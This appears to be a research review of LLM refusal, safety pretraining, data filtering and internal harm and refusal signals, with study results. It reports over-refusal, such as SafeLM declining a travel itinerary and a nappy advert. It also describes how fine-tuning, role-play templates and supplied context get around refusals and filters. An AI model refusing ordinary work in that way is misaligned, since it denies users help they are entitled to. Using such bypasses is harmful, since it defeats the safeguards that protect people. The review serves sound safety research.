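Lowering attack success may also increase over-refusal. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects from the PHTest test set and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The safety-pretrained model gave more helpful answers than the standard one, and the researchers concluded that safety pretraining didn't seem to increase over-refusal. However, in the introduction to the first version of their paper, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

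However, Li, Tang and colleagues found that SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, was less helpful than two models of their own. On 300 everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, SafeLM scored 88.66% for helpfulness, against 93.67% for their standard model and 96.00% for their model with safety reflection. SafeLM refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate for the trip. It also refused to write an advertisement for nappies, saying it wouldn't help promote children's products.

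These are clear over-refusals, but safety pretraining may not have caused them. SafeLM and the standard model in this comparison had different post-training data, and SafeLM was pretrained on six times as much text. Maini and colleagues compared models with nearly the same post-training, which is a better test of the pretraining data. The two results could both be correct if the post-training Maini and colleagues used made their standard model over-refuse too.

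Li, Tang and colleagues also blame over-refusal for SafeLM's low score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. SafeLM scored 13.1%, compared with 27.4% for their standard model. Different instruction training could explain much of that gap. In a direct comparison of answer quality, however, SafeLM beat a set of reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the standard model.

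Sam and colleagues also used Alpaca requests in the timing experiments. Introducing the rewritten text and refusals early made models slightly more willing to answer when they generated text normally. With SafeBeam, it slightly increased over-refusal, although the answers the models did give were more often helpful. Some of the over-refusal attributed to safety pretraining may therefore depend on how the developer runs the model.

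### What attack success leaves out

Attack success is an imperfect substitute for a refusal rate, especially with small models. When Li, Tang and colleagues added strings to the DirectHarm4 requests, their model without verdicts gave no recognisable refusal 89.9% of the time, but the judge found compliance in only 21.2% of answers, so most answers neither recognisably refused nor helped. The researchers note that small models sometimes produce unrelated or incoherent text, which lowers attack success but doesn't show that the models can refuse.

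The judge's instructions also affect the result. Under this study's instructions, an answer counts as compliance if it discusses the harmful behaviour without an explicit and firm refusal, even if the help is vague or partial. Many of OpenAI's safe-completions would probably count as compliance under that rule. A model could therefore improve its score by replacing useful, safe answers with flat refusals.

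Results from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. On the same test of unfinished harmful passages, the attack success rate was 44.1% for Maini and colleagues' standard base model and 9.89% for Li, Tang and colleagues' standard base model. The models had different training data, and the judging may have differed too. The gap is larger than the improvement that either team attributes to its data, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

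The findings also may not apply to commercial models. The largest text model in these experiments had 4 billion parameters, and Reflection trained Beam on about 40 times as much text as Sam and colleagues used. Safety reflection still helped at 4 billion parameters. But among models given verdicts only in post-training, larger ones were much better at recognising harm, so adding verdicts in pretraining may help large models less.

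### Unsafe images from safe training data

Image generators are a useful comparison because researchers can test the effect of filtering without any refusal training. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on image collections with different proportions of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million images, mostly made by other generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe. The researchers removed the flagged images for one version and duplicated them to raise the proportion in others. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to produce unsafe images.

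| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering reduced unsafe outputs with no measurable loss of image quality. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe for the full collection and 26.2% for a collection of one million. Three other classifiers gave different rates but the same overall pattern.

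Friedrich and colleagues describe a 17-fold amplification, because training on 1.2% unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs. This overstates the effect of those images. The model trained without them still produced 16.6% unsafe outputs, so they added only about four percentage points.

To check whether the unsafe outputs came from images the filter had missed, the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged and trained a new model. It still produced 13.6% unsafe outputs. A model trained on filtered photographs and other real images from the web produced 23.1%. The researchers concluded that the model can probably combine safe elements into unsafe scenes, much as the drug models combined harmless facts. For example, a model that has seen people, knives and red paint separately may be able to draw a stabbing.

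Filtering helped more with some subjects than others. Nudity and sexual content in the outputs rose closely with the unsafe share of the training data, but hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. A model may need examples to draw a naked body accurately, but whether a scene is humiliating often depends on how ordinary elements are combined. Even in a model trained with no flagged images, replacing the part that reads prompts with SafeCLIP, a version trained to suppress unsafe concepts, reduced unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 9.6%.

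As with the text models, further training on harmless data weakened the protection. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a collection of attractive images that all four classifiers rated entirely safe. The rate of unsafe outputs from the model with no flagged training images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, possibly because fine-tuning made the model better at drawing whatever the prompt described. The rate also rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points in models that had trained on unsafe images. The gap between the cleanest model and the one with 9.6% unsafe images narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9, so filtering still helped after fine-tuning, but less.

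## Can a model refuse requests about things it was never taught?

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that developers removed from its training data, and it may refuse them more often than a model that knows the subject. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment with small models and medical questions. This evidence shows that such a model can refuse a whole subject, but not that it can pick out the dangerous questions within that subject.

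The experiments on toxic text asked whether cleaner data makes a model behave better. Developers who filter out weapons information have a different aim, which is that a failed refusal should give little away. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 blog post, the non-profit research group argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses. Refusal training and filtering then work on different parts of the same product:

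share of harmful requests answered usefully = share not refused × share of those the model is able to answer

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and knows enough to answer 60% of those. It therefore gives useful help with 6% of harmful requests. If filtering cuts the 60% to 20%, that share drops to 2%. But if knowing less also makes the model worse at recognizing what to refuse, so that it fails to refuse 30% of harmful requests, the share returns to 6%, the same as before filtering.

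### Anthropic's weapons filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic's models. They had no labelled documents for testing classifiers, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to these weapons.

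Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written policy, identified the harmful documents with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The team chose the smaller, cheaper model for the full corpus.

These scores were a poor guide to performance on real documents. The researchers combined the small classifier with Sonnet in a two-step filter, but a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the documents Claude wrote were too unlike real pretraining text.

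To measure the effect of the small classifier alone, the team trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. It drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right, and only the part above 25% reflects knowledge:

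- without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 33%

The reduction would be only about 9% if measured against the raw score. Subtracting the chance level is the better method, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, a true reduction from about 28% to 39% would fit the data. The team also tried several thresholds and reported the result for one of them.

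The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the filter removed a third of a small amount of knowledge. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether either model refused anything, and they left for future work the question of how easily someone could train the knowledge back in.

### Training the knowledge back in

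O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did test that in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post. They filtered biology that could contribute to a weapon from the training data and released the resulting models for anyone to study.

The filter had two stages. The first used a list of about 6,000 key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on dangerous biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the remaining documents were actually about the dangerous material. The classifier used about 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model, and the whole run took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

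The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For their best-balanced model, they used both filtering stages only on the final 50 billion tokens, replacing the removed documents with others that the classifier had cleared. For the first 500 billion, they dropped every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of the total. This crude filter must have removed a lot of harmless biology text, yet general test scores barely changed. EleutherAI took this as a sign that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much, although standard tests could easily miss a gap in specialist knowledge.

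Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so the score alone doesn't reliably measure knowledge. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the options never appear side by side, and the filtered models performed at chance on that version.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of dangerous biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the material but still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful content. Models protected only by circuit breaking regained their knowledge after a small amount of fine-tuning.

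Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it didn't teach the filtered models dangerous biology. In the experiments by Maini and colleagues, training on school maths weakened refusals in every model. The difference makes sense because unrelated training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse but can't supply facts about viruses that were missing from its training data.

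Someone with the right data and enough money could still restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think good data may be the main obstacle. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and are only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

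### Knowledge and propensity

These results seem to contradict the experiments in which filtering out harmful text made refusals less durable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two sets of experiments removed different kinds of thing, and that filtering suppresses knowledge but not propensities. Knowledge, such as how to grow a particular pathogen, is precise and comes from a small share of documents, and a model can't work it out from ordinary sentences. A propensity, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise facts. For example, a model can put together an insult from ordinary words.

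To support the distinction, the researchers attacked the models that Maini and colleagues had released. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing examples of the unwanted behaviour could still get around their training.

The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The two teams used different models and filters, and one counted correct answers while the other counted harmful ones. A proper test would filter both kinds of text from the same corpus and measure both outcomes. The boundary is also unclear, because some precise knowledge survives filtering. The models that Li, Tang and colleagues trained on text about invented drugs inferred the missing harmful facts from the safe ones.

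Willingness to comply is a tendency rather than knowledge, so filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data shouldn't by itself teach a model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't train their models to follow instructions.

### Hiding single words

Filtering may also make refusal harder to teach. A model trained on no text about nerve agents might not recognise a question about them as dangerous, just as models trained on little toxic text were worse at detecting it. Rathi and Radford tested this on models whose training data they had filtered token by token to remove medical knowledge.

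In pretraining, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts each token from the ones before it. Token filtering gives each token a weight *m*, which is 0 if a classifier has flagged the token as medical and 1 otherwise:

loss = −Σ *m* × log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

In the sentence "She took warfarin after lunch", neither version of the method rewards the model for predicting "warfarin", the name of a blood thinner. Masking leaves the word in the input when the model predicts "after", so the sentence still makes sense, but the model can learn something about the word from its surroundings. Removal replaces the word with a placeholder, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

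No existing corpus had medical labels on every token, so Rathi and Radford derived labels from the internal activity of an existing language model. They picked out 600 features, or patterns of activity, that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can get the label rather than just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the corpus.

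Document filtering is much less precise. Only about half the tokens in the documents that the classifier flagged were medical. Most documents in the corpus also contained at least a few medical tokens, so plenty of medical text got past the filter.

An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and their free answers to health questions were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

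Such answers contain no dangerous information, but they could mislead someone who trusts them, so a developer who removes a subject from the training data still has reason to teach the model to decline questions about it.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) independently compared document filtering with token removal in models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and found a smaller advantage for token removal than Rathi and Radford did. It measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. Models needed about 100,000 tokens after document filtering, roughly the length of a short novel, and 230,000 after token removal, or about twice as many. Rathi and Radford's figures for their largest models imply a ratio of almost nine, but the models and filter settings differed. Predicting medical papers well is also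 easier than recovering everything the unfiltered model knows.

Glarou and Jaggi then added their own step, using some of the removed documents at regular intervals during pretraining to push the model away from predicting medical text. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing document filtering alone. They didn't test refusals.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

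Rathi and Radford tested refusal on four chat-trained versions of the 1.8-billion-parameter model: one unfiltered, one with document filtering, one with token masking and one with token removal. They fine-tuned each to refuse common health questions from HealthSearchQA in one sentence and to answer everyday requests from Alpaca normally. They repeated this training three times with different random seeds and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify refusals on questions the models hadn't seen.

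| Pretraining data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The baseline | The baseline |
| Medical tokens removed | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens masked | Slightly below the baseline | Almost none |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than everyday requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

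The model with tokens removed had the least medical knowledge and learned the distinction best, which is the opposite of what the objection implies. But the objection has some support, since masking brought no improvement and the document-filtered model couldn't reliably tell which questions to refuse.

If the refusal rate doubled, the unfiltered model must also have refused at most half of the health questions, even after training meant to make it refuse all of them. Longer or better refusal training might have narrowed the gap. The form of the refusal mattered too. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, token removal still did best, but the document-filtered model refused few everyday requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

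Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusing toxic requests depends on recognising how people are using familiar words, because the words in an insult also occur in harmless text, whereas after token removal the model can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. This could also explain why the other two filtered models did worse. Masking leaves medical words in the model's input, and document filtering leaves many in the corpus, so the words are less unfamiliar in both cases.

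If the explanation is right, the model is declining because it lacks knowledge, which von Recum and colleagues call a "cannot" refusal, even though the developer wants it to decline for a "should not" reason. Researchers often train the two kinds of refusal separately. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that models lost much of their general ability when they learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals. Models trained in the reverse order kept that ability and still learned both kinds.

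Relying on unfamiliarity makes it harder for a developer to teach a model to refuse one subject and discuss another when it has learned neither. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models, with 61 million parameters, to see what the models could tell apart. The filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered one, but they were clearly worse at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

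### When the line runs through a subject

The health questions in this experiment were harmless and the models learned to refuse all of them, so the experiment tests whether a model can refuse a topic, not whether it can recognise danger. With real weapons knowledge, dangerous and useful questions often belong to the same topic, as with the question about viral surface proteins. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar would refuse both vaccine designers and attackers.

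Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied this harder case and found that knowledge of a hazardous topic helps a model refuse requests about it. They gave existing chat models further training on biology papers, with a special token inserted before each hazardous sentence. They then trained the models to refuse hazardous questions unless the token was placed before the answer, in which case the models learned to give the hazardous answer. Only the provider's software can put the token there, and it never does so for the public.

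The researchers compared this with ordinary refusal training, which used the same refusals but left out the hazardous answers. On 166 harmless virology questions, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 refused 97 after ordinary training and 33 after theirs. However, their training made the model less strict with hazardous questions than ordinary training did. It got 17.9% of them right, compared with 1.9% after ordinary training and 79.2% before either kind of training.

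To find out whether knowledge was responsible, Lee and colleagues varied the share of hazardous answers in the training data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. For each run, they calculated how selective the refusals were:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless virology ÷ refusal rate on hazardous biology)

A model that refuses 30% of the harmless questions and 90% of the hazardous ones scores 0.67, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. This doesn't show how a filtered model would behave, because the models' original pretraining also included biology, and training a model on wrong answers is not the same as never teaching it the subject.

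The two findings are compatible. A model may be able to refuse every request about a subject it hasn't learned, but it probably needs some knowledge of the subject to refuse only the dangerous ones. Developers who train a model on a subject so that it can refuse selectively also take on more risk when a refusal fails. Lee and colleagues assume the provider keeps control of the model, and their method isn't designed to protect one that anyone can download and fine-tune. Rathi and Radford suggest a company could instead offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users one that has learned the dual-use material.

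Lee and colleagues also found that an answer can be wrong and still dangerous. They tested RMU, a method meant to make a trained model forget hazardous knowledge. The treated model refused almost none of the hazardous questions and answered 91.2% of them incorrectly. Yet at least one of three automatic judges found usable details, such as materials or quantities, in 13.8% of its answers. Filtered models may behave differently, because RMU is applied after pretraining. Still, low accuracy on a test like WMDP doesn't prove that a model's answers contain nothing usable when it fails to refuse.

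### When the user supplies the information

Filtering can't control what a model reads after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of dangerous biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself, although the person asking could usually find them too.

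Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

Information supplied in a prompt could also weaken refusals. Rathi and Radford tested their models on questions without added context, where medical words stood out as unfamiliar. A model that relies on unfamiliarity to decide when to refuse might answer if a user pasted in a page explaining those words, or described a disease without naming it. Larger models may be more vulnerable to this because they learn more from a few examples in a prompt. Rathi and Radford raise the same concern about filtering in general, and suggest that very capable models might also learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses.

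## Why can a model recognise harm and still answer, or refuse where there is none?

Recognising harm and refusing seem to depend on partly separate signals inside a model, so it can recognise harm and still answer. Further training can weaken the connection between these signals, so that the model still recognises a request as harmful but no longer refuses it. Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, because it learns to associate refusal with harmless words that happened to appear in harmful requests. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

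### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to these activations. Researchers run the model on requests they have already labelled harmful or harmless, leave the model itself unchanged, and look for the weights that best separate the two groups. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, then:

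score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The term *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The higher the score, the more likely the request is to be harmful, by the probe's estimate. A probe can do very little computation, so if it succeeds, the model's activations probably already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Researchers often measure a probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike precision and recall, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

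A probe with a very high AUC may still be detecting wording that usually accompanies harmfulness, rather than harmfulness itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but one, fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in a collection it hadn't seen. When the researchers replaced the dangerous words in harmful requests with innocent ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still classified most of the results as harmful.

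When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset, much better than the probes. The models could evidently judge harm, but the probes had mostly learned something else.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. Removing that direction stops most refusals, and adding it causes them. Other researchers often assumed that this direction also represents harmfulness.

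Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations after the fixed markers that end the user's turn and begin the model's. The model has read the whole request by both points, but the markers affect whether it refuses. When the researchers left them out, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

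At each point, the team averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. It then took the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and calculated which average each was closer to:

*s* = similarity to the refused harmful requests − similarity to the answered harmless requests

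At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped by whether they were harmful, so harmful requests that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. After the markers, the exceptions grouped by whether the model refused them. One harmless request that Llama 3 refused asked how to "strangle" options, an ordinary trading strategy. On average, harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the end of the request and other refused requests a few tokens later.

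So far, the researchers had only read the activations. To test cause and effect, they calculated a harmfulness direction from the average activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from the average activations after the markers. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse, so they needed a task that would separate their effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

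| Change to a harmless request | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| None | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction added | Often changes to "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction added | Generally stays "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly made the model refuse. This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things.

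The distinction between the harm signal and the refusal signal helps explain some jailbreaks. Strings of odd characters and role-play templates generally weakened the refusal signal but often left the harm signal in place. Persuasive rewording sometimes weakened the harm signal too. After the team fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, the models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harm signal for those requests barely changed.

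Zhao and colleagues built a filter called Latent Guard from the harm signal. It correctly classified 78.5% of the harmless requests that Llama 3 had refused, compared with 50.0% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. It was less reliable on disguised harmful requests. With Qwen2, it caught 53.5% of those hidden in role-play templates, while Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. The researchers acknowledge that the filter can fail on unfamiliar kinds of request. They call their work an "existence proof" because they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the two signals may be less separate in other models.

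### When training breaks the connection

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used probes to study the same failure in models that write code. They fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Before and after this training, they fitted a new probe to every layer, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests, and tested each probe on held-out requests. In the late layers, the probes' AUC for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests stayed above 0.97 for all three models. Yet the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a separate cybersecurity test.

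The training may still have changed how the model represents harm. The researchers fitted new probes afterwards, and these could have found the information even in a different form. In a related measurement on five models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turned by an average of 54 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no relation to the original. The part of the model that produces refusals may no longer detect the harm signal, or it may still detect it but be overridden by a tendency to comply that the training created. The probes can't distinguish these explanations. All 600 requests also came from one dataset, so the probes may have relied partly on wording.

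After training on a different set of harmful examples, one of the models was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal on 32 test requests. In 22 of these cases, it started to refuse and then produced harmful content anyway. A safety method that protects only the first few words of a refusal would not prevent these failures.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, as maths training did in the experiments by Maini and colleagues. A model may therefore stop refusing harmful requests even if every sample it was fine-tuned on was labelled harmless.

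Tian and colleagues propose a defence called SafeHold for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. Before training, the company chooses eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. It also records how likely the original model is to begin its answer to each request with every possible token. Each training step then reduces three losses at once:

total loss = loss on the customer's data + 0.6 × change in the first token + 1.0 × loss on the standard refusal

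The middle term is zero when the model's first-token probabilities match the original ones, so it discourages the model from changing how it begins its answers to harmful requests. The last term trains the model to predict every token of the standard refusal, so that it completes a refusal once it has begun one.

The table shows averages for five models, all fine-tuned on harmful examples except in the first column.

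| | Original model | No defence | SafeHold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on harmful code requests | 52.0% | 95.1% | 23.1% |
| Full refusals of harmless requests (XSTest) | 4.3% | 59.0% | 2.7% |
| Programming problems solved | 42.0% | 38.2% | 48.4% |

Attacks succeeded 47.4% of the time against the best of five rival defences. SafeHold needed both of its safety terms. Attacks succeeded 71.9% of the time with only the first-token term and 43.3% with only the standard refusal term. Keeping the first-token term but training on just the first token of the refusal gave a rate of 61.7%, which supports the idea that a model has to learn the whole refusal.

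There are reasons to be cautious about these results. SafeHold is sensitive to its settings. For one model, DeepSeek-Coder, attack success rose from 34.8% to 69.7% when the researchers halved the weight on the standard refusal, and to 59.2% when they doubled it. They compared these weights on the same tests they used for the main results, so the default weight may suit those tests unusually well. Models trained only to comply also refused 59% of harmless requests, which is odd. Other teams should check this baseline, because much of SafeHold's apparent advantage on over-refusal depends on it. Like safety reflection's protection against fine-tuning, SafeHold works only if the company controls the training.

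### Harmless phrases that become cues for refusal

Refusal training can teach a model to react to the wrong part of a request. Suppose the training data pairs a refusal with a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The developer wants the model to refuse to help with theft, but nothing in the sample marks theft as the objectionable part. The model may instead learn to associate refusal with harmless phrases such as "explain the steps", "filing cabinet" and "documents from an office", and then refuse to explain how to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally.

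*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls these harmless parts refusal triggers. To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request while keeping as much of the rest as possible. They gave the resulting harmless requests to a Llama 3 model that other developers had modified to rarely refuse. The model refused 3.6% of them before refusal training and all of them after training on only harmful requests and refusals.

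Adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 71.4%. It fell further, to 45.4%, when the researchers rewrote the test requests to be much less like the originals. The loosest rewrite of the filing-cabinet request was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. The model was therefore more likely to refuse a harmless request the more closely it resembled a harmful one from training.

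The proposed remedy is to add the harmless versions, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. To learn to refuse the request about theft and answer the legal one, a model has to rely on what differs between them. López-Ávila and colleagues similarly used harmless questions close to the boundary when they trained a model to refuse political manipulation.

The researchers compared 248 of these matched requests with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca. The table gives the results for the modified Llama 3.

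| | Before refusal training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals: maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals: harmless requests that seem risky (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Attack success: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

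The matched requests almost eliminated refusals of maths problems, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that seem risky. The researchers write that their method reduces refusals to below their level before training, but every refusal rate in this table remains above that level.

The remedy also made the model answer slightly more of the harmful requests. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Refusals on OR-Bench fell from 98.5% to 57.1%, but attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed refusals worded differently. The model may therefore have answered fewer harmful requests, and refused more harmless ones, than the figures suggest.

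### Does refusal use the harm signal?

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse. A probe could probably detect whether a request is in French, for example, even if the language had no effect on the answer. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

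The probe results from Tian and colleagues come only from reading activations. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* also reads activations, and reports that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. Its stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. That evidence shows that the choice of harmless examples affects over-refusal, but it doesn't identify the internal signal responsible. Zhao and colleagues changed the harm signal, but their finding that it survives harmful fine-tuning comes from reading it.

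Other interventions suggest that refusal does use the harm signal, at least in some models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) removed a harm direction from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, which normally refused 94.5% and 93.0% of the test requests. Removing it at the layer expected to matter most reduced refusals substantially, while removing it at an early or late layer reduced them by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

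The harm signal doesn't always affect the answer, though. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, found that the model detects harm in its middle layers, while the change that produces a refusal comes later and in a nearly unrelated direction. When the researchers added a harm signal at layer 10, its effect faded before the output. This could explain why the model detects harm in several languages but refuses less consistently in some of them.

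*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much refusal depends on harm and on broader moral information. The experiment copied parts of the activations from one request to the other in 42 closely matched pairs. In OLMo-3, copying the broad moral information reproduced 66% of the effect of a full swap on the model's moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. OLMo-3's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and other information that the study didn't identify. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral information reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, so the result for OLMo-3 doesn't apply to every model.

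The same study casts some doubt on how widely the steering result holds. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but the Llama result disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson controlled the size of the change and compared it with changes in random directions. Zhao and colleagues tested older Llama models, so the new result doesn't refute their finding, but their experiment would be more convincing with the same control.

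The angle between a model's harmfulness and refusal directions can't alone establish how separate the two signals are. In Llama 2, the directions have a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. *HARC* (2026) likewise found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers, and proposes training models to couple them more closely. But *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites research showing that refusal involves several directions, and that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles.

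The internal cause of over-refusal is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that needlessly refused requests resemble other refused requests once the model has read the closing markers. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), however, needlessly refused requests overlapped with answered ones at a layer where refused harmful requests were clearly separate. Removing the refusal direction found at that layer cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. If needless refusals don't depend on that direction, weakening it may not fix them and would make the model less safe.

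## How do benchmarks score harmful answers and needless refusals together?

A benchmark that covers both kinds of mistake includes harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Some benchmarks report a separate rate for each, while others combine the two rates into one score. How the designers weight the rates in a combined score can change which of two models ranks higher.

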